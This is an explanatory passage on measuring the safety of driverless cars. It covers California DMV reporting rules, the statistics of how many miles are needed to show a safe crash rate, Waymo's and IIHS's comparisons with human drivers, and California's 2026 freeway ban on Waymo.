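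Test permit holders now report system failures instead. A failure is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, and it counts when it causes the test driver to take over. This excludes cautious takeovers, but it may also exclude bad decisions by the policy, because pulling out in front of a lorry while every component works may not count as a malfunction.

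The California DMV also requires monthly reports of miles driven, cars that get stuck in a traffic lane, and hard braking. Hard braking means slowing by at least 3 m/s, at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. A high count could mean that a car reacts late or that children often run into the road, so companies must also state what the car was braking for, including "no recognized object". These requirements began 120 days after the rules took effect. TÜV Rheinland's regulatory notice *USA* gives the effective date as 28 April 2026, so the requirements began in late August.

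### How far a car must drive

Crashes don't depend on a test driver's nerves, but they are rare. Suppose that a car crashes at random, at a steady rate of λ crashes per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without a crash is e^(−λn). After a clean record of n miles, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains satisfies

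e^(−λn) = 0.05

so λ = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Much the same reasoning showed how little 50 successful lane changes prove.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this calculation to deaths. American drivers were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet must drive

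3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. One death along the way raises the distance to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74. To measure a rate of 1.09 to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, enough for some 96 deaths.

The distance is much shorter for less serious outcomes. The first three rates in the table are Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the cities where it operates.

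| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death, US average | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Researchers can therefore learn about injuries fairly soon, but about deaths only after years. A low injury rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because a policy might avoid many minor collisions and still have an unusual flaw that causes fatal crashes.

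Software updates make the problem worse, because each one produces a new policy and, strictly speaking, restarts the count. Waymo pools all its versions. It argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, that recent versions account for most of the distance, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' systems when they study automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many injuries the fleet has prevented, but it doesn't help much in comparing one version with the next.

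For example, Waymo's cars are in about 0.01 serious crashes per million miles. If an update made them ten times as dangerous, the new version would average one serious crash in 10 million miles, with a 37% chance of having none over that distance. Its crash rate would still be about half the human rate. Waymo uses separate tests and safety arguments, not the crash rate, to decide whether to release each version.

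### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company's own analysts compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
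| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

In the first row, Waymo's vehicles had about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. The count includes crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the expected 404. The reduction was much smaller, 48%, for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

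The total distance almost equals RAND's 275 million miles, but Waymo considers it too short for a significant result on deaths. It therefore includes any deaths among serious crashes and does not report them separately. At the average American rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance.

### Building the human benchmark

The reduction depends as much on the human crash rate as on Waymo's. The company's method comes from papers by its own researchers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. To calculate the human rate, the researchers take crashes from police records and distances from state traffic statistics, then make several adjustments.

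They first restrict the human data to passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, on the kinds of road its cars use. They leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison.

Next they adjust for where in each city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive the same number of miles in each, so their average is 4. If Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, the fair benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. A Waymo rate of 4 would match the unadjusted human average but be 20% below the adjusted benchmark.

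The third adjustment accounts for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo's analysts divide the police figure by 0.68. Without this step, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. The estimate is national and may not fit each city. But the analysts make no such adjustment for airbag crashes, where the reduction is also 82%, so the main result doesn't depend on this adjustment.

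They also count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A company knows only how far its own cars have driven, so comparing its rate with crashes per mile would make its cars look about twice as dangerous as they are.

Because the comparison matches police records, it counts a crash only if there is contact with the Waymo car. If the Waymo car stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash is left out. The human benchmark also leaves out such crashes, so the comparison is fair unless driverless cars cause them more often than people do.

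A crash rate per mile also doesn't account for whether the miles were useful. Suppose a four-mile route has 4 injury crashes per million trips, or 1 per million miles, and a six-mile route to the same place has 4.8 per million trips, or 0.8 per million miles. A policy that took the longer route would lower its crash rate per mile by 20% but raise its passengers' risk on each trip by 20%.

### What outside researchers found

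Anyone can download Waymo's data and repeat the calculation, but they would also be repeating the company's choices. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used a different method. It removed the minor crashes that only a driverless car company would report, instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

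Until June 2025, companies had to report even slight scrapes to the federal government. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Their answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

Waymo's rate of such crashes was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries the reduction was 81%, nearly the same as Waymo's own figure. The close match is partly a coincidence, since the two studies use very different benchmarks, as their injury crashes per million miles show:

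| | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cities, Waymo's analysis | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| All cities, IIHS study | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| San Francisco, Waymo's analysis | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| San Francisco, IIHS study | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |

In San Francisco, one human benchmark is more than five times the other. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including suburbs, and did not weight it towards the streets where Waymo drives. Waymo's injury crash rate is well below both benchmarks, which is strong evidence that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the exact percentage reduction is much less certain.

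Conclusions based on fewer crashes are weaker. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure is based on two crashes. Waymo's cars were in no fatal crashes over the 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so over that distance they would have averaged 1.1, and about a third of the time they would have had none.

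Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which also complicates the comparison because fewer people could be injured. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with passengers. Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is inside, fell by as much as injuries. The airbag figures make it unlikely that empty cars explain most of the reduction in injuries.

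Teoh and colleagues caution that having a lower crash rate than human drivers does not make a driverless service "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it is a lower standard than the competent driver in the international regulation. Waymo agrees that crash rates don't settle whether a car is safe enough to release. It has compared its software in simulation with a model of an attentive, sober driver, but nobody can compute the crash rate of such drivers without knowing how many miles they drive, which is unknown.

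The biggest obstacle to comparing policies from different companies is missing mileage data. Waymo was the only company that published enough for the study. The researchers also read reports of crashes by Cruise and Zoox cars, but they could not compute a crash rate for either company without knowing how far its cars had driven.

### Barred from freeways without a collision

The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco on 5 November 2026. In another incident, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) notes that the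 restriction covers commercial service and driverless testing.

The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway service. It also suspended freeway rides in its other cities. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that highway safety problems had already led the company to halt freeway rides in California once earlier in 2026.

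Waymo's reply and the DMV's concern are compatible. The company's crash comparison could not have included any of this conduct, because it stopped in June, excluded freeways and counted only crashes. Even if each of the four cars had caused an injury crash on city streets before July, the total would have risen from about 182 to 186, and the reduction would still have rounded to 82%.

Regulators have good reason to act before a car that drives into a road closure injures someone, because getting a reliable freeway crash rate would require waiting for crashes to happen. Road workers rely on drivers to stay out of closures, and a software fault can send many cars into the same place, as it did with three cars on Highway 101.

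The ban could itself cause injuries. If Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers is as large on freeways as on city streets, moving freeway trips to human drivers will cause injuries that nobody will trace back to the ban. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying moderately better cars early prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. But the argument depends on a freeway crash rate, which Waymo has not published.

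California's new rules partly address the gap by recording conduct as well as crashes. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a notice that police can issue when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, whether or not it hits anything. Any report of a stuck car must include whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. Many published driving rewards leave out such effects on people outside the car.

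The number of police notices will have some of the same weaknesses as the number of disengagements, because it depends on how often officers see a violation and decide to write it up. The rules also give no way to weigh a car in a construction closure against an injury a human driver would have caused. The DMV had to make that judgement itself, and it restricted the cars only on freeways.
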